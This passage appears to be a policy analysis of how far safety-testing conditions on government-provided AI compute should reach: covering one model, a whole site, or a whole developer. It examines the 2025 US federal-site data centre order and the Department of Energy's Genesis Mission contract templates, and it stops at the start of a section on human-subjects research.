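# Safety-testing conditions on public compute: covering one model or the whole developer

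## What a testing condition on public compute is and how far it can reach

A testing condition on public compute is a term in a grant, lease or access agreement that requires an AI developer to submit models for safety testing in return for computing power from a government. "Compute" means processing power, mostly the specialised chips in data centres that train and run AI models. The drafter must decide which models the term covers, because a developer may have a dozen models and may have made only one, or part of one, on the government's machines.

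*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, loosely defines public compute as initiatives that use government funds to give particular groups access to computing resources. For questions of testing, it makes sense to include computing power that a government only hosts, for instance on public land, because a landlord can set terms too. The schemes differ a lot. The US Department of Energy runs large general-purpose supercomputers. Some governments build machines specifically for AI, and some support networks of smaller data centres. India, under its IndiaAI mission, subsidises approved users who choose their own chips or cloud access.

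Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR), one of the schemes built for AI, is a suite of advanced computers for public researchers, universities and small and medium-sized firms, according to the government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The *UK Compute Roadmap* promises over £1 billion to make it twenty times larger by 2030. Start-ups and university spinouts can now also use it, with access worth around £20 million a year, according to Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups*. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) is turning a similar pilot scheme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), into a lasting programme for researchers, start-ups and small businesses.

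### Why a state would ask for testing

Davies and Vipra argue that because public money funds the compute, access to it should produce public benefits. They suggest that facilities could write safety testing into their terms with help from regulators and standards bodies. An earlier paper by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023), argues from risk, since the most advanced systems need very large amounts of compute and tend to develop abilities that nobody predicted. It adds that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it is centralised, easy to count and hard to duplicate. The paper proposes tiered access to the AIRR, under which users who want more compute have to show responsible use or accept outside review of their systems.

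Funders would also be embarrassed to have paid for something harmful. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (2022), Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane worried that criminals, propagandists or autocratic governments could misuse general-purpose models that researchers had trained with NAIRR resources.

In the United States, the federal government mostly depends on developers' consent to test a model before release. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Its section on these models states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House finalised the framework in August but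 had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A bill from November 2026 would make reviews compulsory, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports, but it has only reached committee. A testing condition on public compute differs from a licence because the developer can decline the compute, and if it accepts, it has agreed to the tests.

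The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tests models with automated question sets and red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model and try to break its safeguards. It also studies how much more harm a person could do with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models before and after release, and developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

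A tester can question a public chatbot without anyone's permission, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model or a version with the safeguards off. A testing condition is therefore most useful for models the state cannot otherwise access. Its scope matters because those models may be on machines the state neither owns nor pays for.

### Trigger and coverage

Any testing condition has to define both a trigger and its coverage. The trigger is what brings a developer under the duty to test, such as accepting a grant, signing a lease, or passing a spending threshold. Coverage is the set of models or activities that the duty then applies to.

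The trigger for testing is easy to confuse with its scope. "Recipients of public compute must submit to safety testing" gives the trigger but doesn't specify which models must be tested. Suppose a start-up accepts a month on a public supercomputer. One agreement might require it to submit only the model it trained that month, while another with the same trigger might require it to submit every model it makes anywhere.

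Coverage can have at least three widths:

- Under model-level scope, the duty covers only models that the recipient trained, wholly or partly, on the public compute.
- Under site-level scope, it covers every model that anyone develops, runs or stores at the publicly supported facility. A US order of January 2025 on AI data centres at federal sites took this course.
- Under developer-level scope, it covers all of the recipient's models, wherever the recipient trained them.

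Suppose a company trained a chemistry model at a public computing facility. It trained a coding assistant on its own chips but serves it to customers from that facility. It has never used the facility to train or run its flagship chatbot. Model-level scope covers the chemistry model, site-level scope adds the coding assistant, and only developer-level scope covers the chatbot.

The people who first proposed conditions of this sort wrote more about what would trigger them than about which systems they would cover. In the tiered scheme of Whittlestone and colleagues, users above a compute threshold would "subject systems to external review or scrutiny", but the proposal doesn't specify which systems. Davies and Vipra don't specify this either. Anderljung and colleagues came closest to a definite answer when they suggested that the NAIRR could expect models trained on its compute to be available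 to researchers through its platform. That expectation applies at the model level, though it is meant for outside study in general rather than for a government test.

### Where a model gets made

Model-level scope depends heavily on the word "trained", which is vaguer than it looks. A model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, which developers produce through a lot of work on many machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this work as a series of overlapping stages that use different resources and techniques. Different developers sometimes carry out different stages.

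Before the main training run, researchers train small trial models to learn which designs, data mixtures and settings work. Others collect and clean the training data, filtering out duplicates and harmful material. Some of that data may be synthetic, meaning an existing model generated it. In the long main run, called pretraining, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and other material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies this stage as particularly sensitive to policies on access to compute or data.

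Post-training turns the raw result into something useful. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. A developer can also use one model to make another. In distillation, it trains a new model on an existing one's outputs, which gives the new model much of the older one's ability without repeating the whole process. A derivative model is one that a developer makes from another by distillation, fine-tuning or merging.

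A developer doesn't have to do all of this in one place. From one stage to the next, it carries over a dataset, a set of weights, or sometimes just the knowledge of which settings worked best, and all of these are easy to move.

Pretraining and the other final runs also seem to take a minority of developers' spending on research and development compute, though the evidence covers only three companies. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on this compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that, roughly 10%, paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. This is an outside estimate for a single year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has since examined the stock-market filings of two Chinese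 developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final runs took a minority of their spending too.

The phrase "trained on public compute" is hard to apply in some cases. If a developer ran only its experiments on the state's machines, most people would say that it trained its product somewhere else, even though the product owes its design to those experiments. If the developer pretrained on its own chips and did two weeks of post-training on public ones, the product was partly trained on public compute, and someone has to decide how small a part counts. Distillation is even harder to classify, because the new model may have been trained entirely on private chips while the model it learned from was trained on public ones.

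Derivative models can also be very cheap to make. According to figures that Anderljung and colleagues collected, training GPT-3 (a large language model from 2020) had cost around $4.6 million, and in 2022 OpenAI charged $120 to fine-tune it on a million tokens, the word fragments that such models read. Those prices are old, and post-training at the leading companies has since grown far larger in scale. But a small derivative still needs very little compute, so a developer can make one almost anywhere. A developer can therefore divide its work between funded and unfunded machines in ways that shrink a model-level duty (work-splitting), even without meaning to.

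### The opening case for each scope

The argument for model-level scope is mostly about fairness. The public paid for the compute, so the state asks to test the model developed on it. A minister can easily defend that, and a developer will struggle to call it overreach. This scope is also the least likely to deter applicants. Davies and Vipra warn that overly restrictive requirements could deter valuable research, and a duty limited to the funded model leaves the rest of a recipient's work alone. Testing publicly funded models also directly addresses the concern, raised by Anderljung and colleagues, that public money might pay for a model that criminals then use.

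A model's capabilities do not depend on who paid for the chips. Testers looking for dangerous capabilities should start with a developer's most capable model, and a condition that covers the whole developer lets them do so. Proposals for entity-based regulation, which would regulate the company rather than the individual model, are based on similar reasoning.

British start-ups and spinouts share access worth around £20 million a year, while OpenAI alone spent an estimated $500 million on final training runs in 2024. The comparison is rough because it sets a shared pool against one very large company, but the gap is wide enough that a leading company using part of a scheme that size would almost certainly train its best model elsewhere. A condition covering only the model trained on public compute would then give testers access to a minor model. A condition covering the whole developer is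 also harder to avoid, since it still applies if the company moves a training run to another data centre.

A state that lends a company a small amount of compute asks a lot in return if it wants to inspect everything the company makes. A company with its own data centres can decline the offer, in which case the condition produces no tests. The drafters also have to define "the developer", because a company may train models through a subsidiary or a joint venture, and a duty that names only the firm that signed the agreement could miss both.

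Site-level scope, which covers any model at the facility, avoids some of the difficulties of covering one model or the whole developer. Nobody has to work out where each stage of training took place. The condition applies even if a model arrived partly trained, or arrived finished and only serves customers from there. The state has an obvious claim to set rules for a place it owns or pays for, and the operator already controls who gets in. However, the boundary has little to do with risk, because an identical model in a private data centre falls outside it. The scope can also be wider than expected, since a facility that rents space to other firms may hold models that the recipient had no part in making. Site-level scope hardly works for schemes such as vouchers that researchers can spend with any cloud company, because there is no single site to attach a duty to.

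The choice among the three scopes matters little for a university group whose only model was trained on a public machine, because all three cover nearly the same thing. It starts to matter when the recipient is a company with large resources of its own.

### Why look at older funding rules

Few public compute agreements contain a testing condition, so existing practice can't settle how far one can reach. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) lists conditions of access such as research merit in the UK and, elsewhere, a ban on resale. A few months later, Davies and Vipra found that some jurisdictions were exploring requirements for open publication or public benefit, but that the specific mechanisms were still "underdeveloped".

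Other funding conditions have a much longer record. For decades the US government has attached rules to money for research on human subjects, genetic engineering and stem cells, and civil rights duties to federal funds in general. More recently it put conditions on subsidies for chip factories. In each case somebody had to decide whether a rule would cover only the funded project or the whole institution, and the institutions then had years to adapt, comply, complain or go to court. These cases provide a kind of evidence about scope that AI policy does not yet have.

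The comparison is loose in at least two ways. Many universities depend on federal money and cannot easily refuse it, whereas a large AI developer often can. Also, a laboratory that keeps funded and unfunded work apart has to separate rooms, equipment and staff time, while an AI developer may only have to copy a file.

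## The 2025 US order on federal sites: every model at the site

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land to companies to build very large AI data centres. One lease term required the companies to help the government evaluate every AI model at the site.

The order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), required each department to look for at least three suitable sites by the end of February 2025 and announce winning bidders by the end of June. The target for full operation was the end of 2027.

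### Land and permits, but no processors

The government offered no chips, so the companies had to buy their own, and the government used one lease term to push them to get a share of those from American factories. The companies would also pay for the data centres, which they could own, and pay fair market value for the land. They would cover the agencies' environmental reviews, the new clean power, the transmission lines and the cost of eventually taking everything down.

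In return, the winning bidders got a large piece of land and help with the paperwork. Agencies had to prioritize these projects, aiming to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025. The Energy Department also had to help the bidders find spare capacity on the electricity grid. A company in a hurry might value these benefits highly, but they cover only a small part of a data centre's cost. For example, the investment firm Brookfield expects to put $100 billion into a later project at a former uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, with about 70% going to equipment such as servers and chips, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026).

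The order involved public compute only in the loosest sense. The public didn't buy any chips, so the fairness argument for model-level scope hardly applies. The government was setting terms as a landlord, and a company that disliked them could build on private land and wait longer for its permits.

### The evaluation clause, phrase by phrase

The clause, section 4(h)(v), is one of ten terms that the two departments had to write into their leases or contracts. The order put no duty on companies directly, and a company would take on the duty only by signing a lease. The departments had to include the terms only as far as their legal powers and the public interest allowed, so a department that saw a good reason might have softened this one or left it out.

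The order placed the duty on "non-Federal parties owning or operating frontier AI data centers". A non-federal party is a private company that has a contract with one of the two departments under the order. A frontier AI data centre is one capable of developing, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or beats the state of the art. This definition depends on the data centre's capability, so a company with a big enough facility would owe the duty even if it trained only small models there.

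Each of these companies had to "sign a memorandum of understanding" with the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the AI Safety Institute at NIST, which the government has since renamed CAISI. A memorandum of understanding usually records what two sides intend to do, and it is often not enforceable in the way a contract is. The order left most of the memorandum's contents open. The memorandum was meant "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations", but the clause sets no deadline for handing over a model, doesn't require testing before release, doesn't mention versions with the safeguards off, and sets no consequences for a model that does badly. A company might have signed a fairly empty memorandum and still kept to its lease, a serious weakness that a wider scope would not have fixed.

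The order covers AI models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site". It defines an AI model so broadly that a spam filter would count, and the clause sets no minimum size or capability. "Developed" and "modified" together cover pretraining and fine-tuning. "Run" adds a finished model that serves customers from the site, and "stored" adds an unused copy on a disk. "Acquired" would cover a model that the company bought or downloaded from another developer.

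The clause also covers models that a company develops, runs and so on "in the course of work performed on the site", which presumably adds something to "at the site". For example, if engineers at the site train a small model by distillation, using the outputs of a large model in another data centre, they are arguably running the large model in the course of their work on the site, even though it isn't on federal land. But the same reading would cover any commercial chatbot that a technician at the site consults, and the drafters can hardly have meant that. They may have carried the phrase over from the security term just above it in the list, where nearly identical wording applies to equipment and data as well as models.

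The sentence ends by stating its purpose, which is to assess "the national-security or other significant risks" of the models. This isn't much of a limit, because it includes "other significant risks" as well as national-security ones.

### Four models under the clause

Suppose the company from the earlier example, with its chemistry model, coding assistant and flagship chatbot, now leases a federal site and runs a frontier data centre there. It also rents some of its processors to a start-up.

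The company trains the chemistry model at the site, so the evaluation clause covers it. The clause sets no time limit on "developed", which suggests that the model stays covered after the company moves it elsewhere. The clause doesn't mention derivative models, so their status is less clear. If the company copies the weights to a private data centre and fine-tunes them there, it could argue that the result is a new model that wasn't developed at the site.

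The coding assistant was trained elsewhere, but the clause covers it because the company runs it at the site. The clause applies to models, not individual copies, so one copy at the site would seem to bring in the assistant even if most of its customers use copies in other places. The clause is weak on timing, because the company could release the assistant from its private data centres and bring it to the site months later, in which case the evaluators would first see the model when it was already on sale.

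On any ordinary reading, the clause does not cover the flagship chatbot, which is trained and kept elsewhere. Only the phrase "work performed on the site" could bring it in, for instance if the company used the chatbot there to teach a smaller model. The clause could therefore leave out a company's most capable model.

That would probably happen less often than under a condition on a small public supercomputer. The order was for sites big enough to train frontier models, and bidders generally had to describe the frontier training they planned to do there. A company that has put tens of billions of dollars into a site will probably want to use it for its best work. Still, a site's boundary can be an odd limit for a condition. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), a later offer of land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, allows bidders to put part of a project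 off the federal property. Under a clause like the 2025 one, different duties could apply in two neighbouring buildings on the same campus.

The start-up's model is the hardest case of the four. The model is plainly covered, because the start-up trains it at the site. But the start-up doesn't own or operate the data centre and has no contract with either department, so it has no agreement to sign. The duty falls on the company that rents out the processors, which may have no right to hand over its tenant's weights or even look at them. That company could fix this by writing the duty into the rental contract, but the clause doesn't require it to.

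This gap is odd because other parts of the order clearly allowed for tenants. Bidders could plan for training by "third-party partners", and the departments could not require the owner and operator to be the same company. Another lease term required plans for making spare computing power available to start-ups and small firms.

Brookfield, which will develop and operate the Paducah data centre, is an investment firm, not an AI developer. In July 2026 its spokesperson told WTOP News that it was still in talks with commercial partners who might use the space. If the 2025 clause had applied, Brookfield would have signed the memorandum, and the developer that trained the models might have had no obligations to the government.

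### How far the other lease terms reached

Three more of the ten lease terms dealt with models but differed in scope. The table applies all four terms to the same four models.

| Model | Evaluation | Security standards | Investment reporting | Government access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry model, trained at the site | Covered | Covered | Covered if it also operates there | Covered |
| Coding assistant, trained elsewhere and run at the site | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
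| Flagship chatbot, trained and kept elsewhere | Not covered, unless work at the site uses it | Not covered, unless work at the site uses it | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up's model, trained at the site by a tenant | Covered, but the tenant has no duty to sign | Covered | Covered if it also operates there, but the tenant has no duty to report | Covered, but only the owner or operator has a duty |

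The security term required companies to follow government-chosen standards for protecting equipment, data and model weights. Its scope is almost the same as the evaluation clause's, with "used" in place of "run". Read literally, it would still apply to the chemistry model's weights in a private data centre, since the company developed them at the site.

Under the investment reporting requirement, companies had to tell the government who funded the facility and any AI models "operating in" it. For the coding assistant, that included whoever funded its development, even though it was developed elsewhere. The departments could also limit an investor's involvement on national security grounds.

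The government access term was narrower, because it covered only models "developed on Federal sites". Owners and operators had to work with the government to regularly assess what those models meant for national security, which was a second evaluation duty of a sort. Where appropriate, they also had to commit to giving the government access to the models for national security uses, at market rates or similar.

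Access also extended to "critical resources derivative of such models". This differs from "models and their derivatives" because the resource has to be critical, and the order defines neither "critical" nor "resources". But the phrase could well cover an important fine-tuned version of the chemistry model that the company made on its own machines, which the evaluation clause may miss. A drafter could have closed that gap by borrowing the idea from two paragraphs further down in the order.

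None of the ten terms covered all of a company's models. Coverage depended on location, as it does under a rule that US civil rights law applies to some companies.

### Revocation, and what later solicitations kept

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, in section 4 of Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The Energy Department first requested bids under Trump that September (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, 2025), so it almost certainly never signed a lease under the old order or tested the clause.

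The plan to use federal land continued after Biden's order was revoked. In April 2025, with the order still in force, the Energy Department asked for information on 16 possible sites, a request the law firm Perkins Coie (2025) judged largely consistent with the order. The day after the revocation, the department picked four sites to go forward: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River in South Carolina. Trump's order also directs departments to offer land for data centres, but it has no term on evaluating models.

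The solicitations also seem to have dropped the evaluation term, though the evidence is incomplete. The Oak Ridge request has headings for insurance, workforce and foreign connections, but none for model evaluation. Its basic lease terms cover matters such as utilities, government entry and restoring the land afterwards. But the list isn't exhaustive, and the department reserves the right to add requirements. An evaluation duty could still appear in a final lease or in a separate contract, such as one of the department's research agreements with AI developers.

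One of the Oak Ridge terms would help with the tenant problem. A leaseholder can't sublet without the department's written approval, which the department may withhold "for any justifiable reason". The department could approve a sublease only if the tenant agrees to evaluations. That might work for a developer that subleases a whole building, but probably not for one that rents processors by the hour, since hourly rental is usually a service contract and not a sublease.

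The department seems interested in getting computing power from these deals. Applicants for the Idaho site could discuss providing some to the government, according to *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's summary of the request.

By August 2026 the department was not accepting the proposals it had requested for Oak Ridge, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. But at Savannah River, it chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data centre. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* notes that this was not a final award, so the department could still have asked for an evaluation term at that point.

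## What public compute agreements require in 2026

The Energy Department also shares its own computing power through programmes such as the Genesis Mission, which began in 2025 and aims to use AI to speed up scientific research. The department's sample contracts apply some duties to the funded project, some to work at a government site, and some to the whole company and its parent. The main safety-testing duty is in an optional attachment and probably covers only models from the project.

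The Department of Energy gives recipients compute through the American Science Cloud, which links AI models, scientific data and computing resources across its national laboratories (Department of Energy, *American Science Cloud*). The first funding round gave access to 342 organisations, including universities and private companies (GovCIO Media, *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*, 2026). The funding call also offers about $294 million in total, in awards of $500,000 to $5 million, according to *The Genesis Mission*, a notice from the university NJIT. Even the largest award is about 1% of the estimated $500 million that OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, not counting the supercomputer access.

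By December 2025, 24 organisations, including the large AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, had signed memorandums of understanding with the Department of Energy, according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). The announcement doesn't mention safety testing or promise anyone compute, and some of the companies that signed may mostly supply models and chips to the programme.

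### Two layers of contract

The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) is a set of templates that the department posted on 2 July 2026. Winning teams negotiate from them, so signed contracts may differ. The official listing for the call, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), also includes a file labelled as a second revision, so some clauses may have changed. The templates come from one department, which isn't enough to show what public compute agreements usually require.

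Each winner signs a funding agreement with the department. The agreement is an "other transaction", a US legal category for contracts that are not purchases, grants, cooperative agreements or loans. Fewer standard rules apply to this category, so the department has fairly wide discretion over the terms and could probably add a testing clause without changing any regulation. It would need to add the clause before signing, because later substantive changes require the winner's written consent. The last deadline in the call is 17 December 2026, so some agreements have probably not been signed yet.

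The members of a project team also sign a project agreement among themselves. If the team includes a national laboratory, the department prefers a template called the AI Bridge agreement, which is between the contractor that runs the laboratory and the outside participant. A Data Use Agreement, a long table of terms on data, models and safety, can go with it and contains the testing duty. The department isn't a party to the project agreement, but the awardee has to send the department a signed copy as part of the first milestone.

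### One contract, several scopes

The table lists nine terms from the Department of Energy's templates. The first eight come from the funding agreement and the last from the optional Data Use Agreement.

| Term | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign control | The awardee, its parent company and the members of the project team | Sister companies and subsidiaries outside the team |
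| Ban on stopping staff from reporting fraud or waste | All the awardee's employees and contractors | Staff of the parent and sister companies |
| Criminal record and unpaid federal tax | The awardee, when it signs | Other companies in the group |
| Work in the United States | Work under the agreement, including subcontractors' work | The awardee's other work |
| Intellectual-property warranty | All data and AI artifacts used, provided or delivered under the agreement | Models that the project never uses |
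| Site safety rules | Work at a site that the department owns or controls | Work anywhere else |
| Audit of records | Records that bear on the funded research | The awardee's other records |
| Lobbying ban | Money from the award | The awardee's own money |
| Safety review (optional) | Potentially harmful models or datasets, before release or outside use | Internal use, and probably models from outside the project |

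Article 5.2, on foreign control, is among the widest conditions. While the agreement lasts, no "country of concern", such as China or Russia, may own, control or direct the awardee, its parent company or any member of the project team. This applies even if the foreign owner has nothing to do with the project. The awardee must report a change of control immediately. If the department finds a serious risk that it can't otherwise reduce, it can withhold payment, take money back or end the contract.

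Article 5.6 is much narrower. It covers only work under the agreement, which must take place in the United States unless the department grants a waiver. A company could build its funded model in Chicago and every other model in Dublin and still comply. The awardee must also pass the rule on to its subcontractors. The evaluation clause in the 2025 order on federal sites had no similar pass-on requirement for tenants.

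The site safety rules are a small example of conditions that apply to a site. Anyone who works at a department site under the agreement must follow the site operator's environmental, safety and health requirements, and the laboratory can order the work to stop if they don't. These rules were written with laboratory accidents in mind, but a laboratory could similarly attach a rule about models to its own machines.

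The scope of each term seems to depend on the harm it guards against. A hostile government that controls a company can reach anything the company has, so the department asks about the company and its owner. People get hurt where the work happens, so safety rules apply to the work site. By that reasoning, a duty to test for dangerous capabilities should apply wherever the most capable models are, and a large developer's are probably outside the project.

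Company-wide terms are therefore ordinary in this contract, even for an award of $500,000, which is some evidence that a state can attach them to modest support. It is weak evidence that developers would accept company-wide testing, because the existing terms require very little of most of them. A typical American company meets the foreign-control rule without doing anything. A duty to test all its models would require it to hand over unreleased work repeatedly, and a company with its own data centres might well decide that $5 million wasn't worth it.

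### Which models count

The funding agreement defines "AI artifact" to include datasets, code, models and their weights, prompts, outputs, synthetic data and documentation, as long as someone "created, used, or improved" them under the project agreement. Because the definition includes "used", a commercial chatbot that a project researcher uses to clean data is arguably an AI artifact, even if its developer built it years earlier on private chips.

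A "project AI artifact" is narrower, because it includes only what the team develops in the funded work. The Data Use Agreement adds a third term, "background AI artifact", for anything a party owned or controlled before the agreement. A drafter could use these definitions to set how much a testing duty covers. A duty to test project AI artifacts would be close to model-level scope, while a duty to test all AI artifacts would also cover the models the team relied on.

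None of these definitions depends on whose chips trained the model, which avoids some of the trouble with the phrase "trained on public compute". If the team pretrains a model on private machines and does two weeks of post-training at a laboratory, nobody has to decide whether two weeks is enough, because the model is a project AI artifact either way. But the definitions depend on what counts as the project's work. A company could learn during the project which settings worked best, train a commercial model with those settings on its own machines, and say that the new model was never part of the project.

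The intellectual-property terms cover a model's origins in more detail. Under Article 4.1, the awardee promises that, to the best of its knowledge, the data and AI artifacts it uses, provides or delivers don't infringe anyone's rights. When it delivers a finished model, it must also certify that it has reviewed all the datasets, software libraries and pre-trained models used to build it. The Department of Energy can ask to inspect documents showing the data's sources and licences.

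This requirement exists for copyright and licensing reasons, but it would also help a safety tester. If the team distilled a small model from a larger one, the review should include the larger model, since the team used it in training. The certificate doesn't have to name each component, but a state that wanted to test the models behind a funded model could ask the awardee what its review covered. The awardee could still miss or withhold something, but the contract already requires it to do the review.

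The certification is only retrospective, though, so it doesn't cover models that the awardee later makes from the funded one. The Data Use Agreement defines a "fine-tuned model", but only to settle who owns it. The parties can choose ownership by whoever did the work, joint ownership, or a split in which the laboratory owns the training code and the participant owns the weights. The agreement offers no similar choice about who has to test the model.

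### The safety review in the Data Use Agreement

The requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities is in the "Safety Review" row of the Data Use Agreement, not in the funding agreement's main articles or data-rights appendices. The row applies to models or datasets "that could enable harmful capabilities", such as pathogen design, chemical weaponisation and attacks on critical infrastructure. Before sharing such a model or dataset with anyone outside, the parties must red-team it and assess its safety under whichever NIST standard applies to the project.

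Teams must test a model before release or external use, whether or not they used the department's supercomputers. A separate row on computing power requires users to follow the laboratory's policies, allocation rules and security controls, but it doesn't mention model testing. A team that used the supercomputers heavily but kept its model in-house would therefore have no duty to test it. That could matter a lot if a company plans to use a powerful model internally for months before selling it.

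The row's coverage is less certain. It refers to "models or datasets" without limiting them to the project, so read literally, it could cover any dangerous model that either party is about to release. A company would object, probably successfully, that the whole agreement is about a joint project and that no company would give up control over its main product in one row of a table. If the department wanted the wider reading, it would need to state it in the agreement.

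The laboratory and the participant do the testing themselves, whereas under the 2025 order companies would have arranged evaluations with the government's AI Safety Institute. A national laboratory can at least check the developer's work, and it may know far more about pathogens or power grids than the developer does, but it also has a stake in the project's success. The row doesn't specify who decides that a model "could enable" harm, which is the decision that starts the process. Two partners keen to publish could therefore agree that their model is harmless and skip the test.

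Several other rows support the review. The parties must:

- write a plan for responsible AI that follows NIST's risk management framework
- use agreed test suites to look for bias, security problems and weaknesses in robustness
- publish a model card with each released model, covering its limits and known risks
- keep training and evaluation logs that are good enough to support a safety audit

These requirements are fairly demanding as written. They could be a lot of work for a small university group, which might have no other reason to keep logs of that quality.

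A bad test result has no fixed consequence. The parties "may" restrict access to a high-risk model or decide not to release it publicly. If they release it, they must add safeguards that they themselves judge to match the risk.

Enforcement is also much weaker than for foreign control. If the laboratory and the participant disagree about the review, the Bridge agreement has them try to settle it together and then go to mediation. Either side can leave the agreement with 30 days' notice. Safety restrictions continue after the agreement ends only "as applicable by law and funding agreements", which is vague because the funding agreement contains no such test. One useful protection is that the parties can't make material changes to the signed Data Use Agreement without the department's approval, so they couldn't drop the review on their own just before a launch.

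### Open models without a review

A team doesn't have to sign a Data Use Agreement. The Department of Energy provides a second version of the Bridge agreement for teams that don't sign one, and that version has no safety review.

This second version is for open projects. The parties can't exchange anything they consider proprietary. They agree to put whatever they generate, including model weights, under an open-source licence, and they intend to make it public once it is finished. Unlike the first version, this one has no safety review, even though it expects teams to publish their weights. Releasing weights is hard to undo because anyone can keep a copy and fine-tune it, so the case for a test before release is stronger for this version.

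The drafters may have had good reasons for leaving the safety terms out of open projects. The Data Use Agreement mostly exists to protect confidential information, and an open project has little of it, so the drafters probably dropped the safety terms along with the rest of the agreement. Many of the models will also be harmless. At Savannah River, for example, researchers want to use AI to understand the gases released when they turn nuclear waste into glass, according to GovCIO Media, and a model for that purpose doesn't need red-teaming for bioweapons. But the funding call also includes biology and chemistry-related fields, and a model that designs useful molecules can sometimes design harmful ones.

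The open version keeps some checks. Each party must comply with export controls and give the other 30 days to object before publishing, although the publisher only has to consider the objection. A team could add its own safety review to the statement of work, but it would be simpler for the department to move the existing review into the funding agreement, where it would apply to every project.

The funding agreement favours publication even outside the open version. Every awardee must submit a data plan that lists the software, datasets and models it will release as open source and gives specific reasons for any departure from normal open-source terms. This duty covers only what the project develops, so it is another case where the department has specified exactly which outputs a rule applies to. It also shows that project-level reporting on models is already routine in the programme.

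### Testing without a testing clause

The government could test some of these models anyway, because the data-rights appendices give it a copy and broad permission to use it. The open version of the appendix gives the government "unlimited rights" in everything the awardee delivers, meaning it can use the material for any purpose and let others do the same. The templates count models as data, so once a team delivers a model's weights, the department could pass them to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, without asking the team again.

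The proprietary version is more restrictive. The awardee can mark a model as protected for a set number of years, which stops the government from sharing it with anyone except its contractors, apart from limited disclosure to evaluate the work. Since CAISI is part of the government, it could apparently still run tests. With the weights, testers could also try to remove the safeguards themselves instead of waiting for the developer to supply a version without them.

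This power is real, but it covers only what the team delivers. The awardee doesn't have to deliver a larger model that it used along the way, and it generally doesn't have to delay a release until the government finishes testing. The secrecy rules come closest to requiring a delay. The department may review the project's work at any time to decide whether to classify it, and an awardee that believes it has produced something classifiable must restrict access for up to 30 days while the department considers it.

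The template for building a model includes optional bracketed wording that could be used as a test. It would require the finished model to show "interpretability, control, and robustness against adversarial attacks". Under the milestone-payment version of the contract, the department pays only after it accepts the work, so it could refuse to pay for a model that failed. This gives the department a stronger position than anything in the Data Use Agreement. Under the reimbursement version, the department advances money for costs during the project, so refusing a finished model would have less effect.

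However, the optional wording is mostly about whether people can understand and control the model and whether it resists attack, which is different from testing for dangerous capabilities. A model could do well on all three and still give its authorised users effective instructions for making a nerve agent.

The funding agreement also doesn't clearly require an awardee to report a dangerous capability that it finds by accident. The awardee must promptly report events such as serious injuries, environmental violations and more than $50,000 of damage to government equipment. It must also report incidents likely to attract media attention, which might include an alarming model, but a company could reasonably think that an unpublished test result wasn't an incident.

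### The same company under a Genesis award

Suppose the company from the earlier examples wins an award to build its chemistry model with a national laboratory. This time it makes the model by fine-tuning its flagship chatbot on the laboratory's data, and its engineers use the coding assistant to write the software. A sister company is training an unrelated biology model.

The foreign-control rule applies to the company and its parent whatever they are working on. The intellectual-property warranty covers the chemistry model because the team delivers it, and the chatbot and coding assistant because the team uses them. Before certifying that it has the rights it needs, the company must also review the chatbot, because the chatbot is the pre-trained model behind the chemistry model.

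The safety review is narrower than either of these. If the team signs a Data Use Agreement and the chemistry model could help someone make a chemical weapon, the company and the laboratory must test the model before release. If the team chooses the open version instead, they can publish the weights without that review. Either way, the company's flagship chatbot probably wouldn't need the review. If the chatbot is already public, its release can't trigger a test, and if it isn't, the company can argue that the review covers only the joint project.

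The department could close that gap by extending the review to every model the awardee makes. The review still wouldn't cover the sister company's biology model, because the awardee is only the company that signed. Copying the wording of Article 5.2 wouldn't help much, since it adds the parent and the project team but not the parent's other subsidiaries.

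## Human-subjects research: assurances that extended to whole institutions

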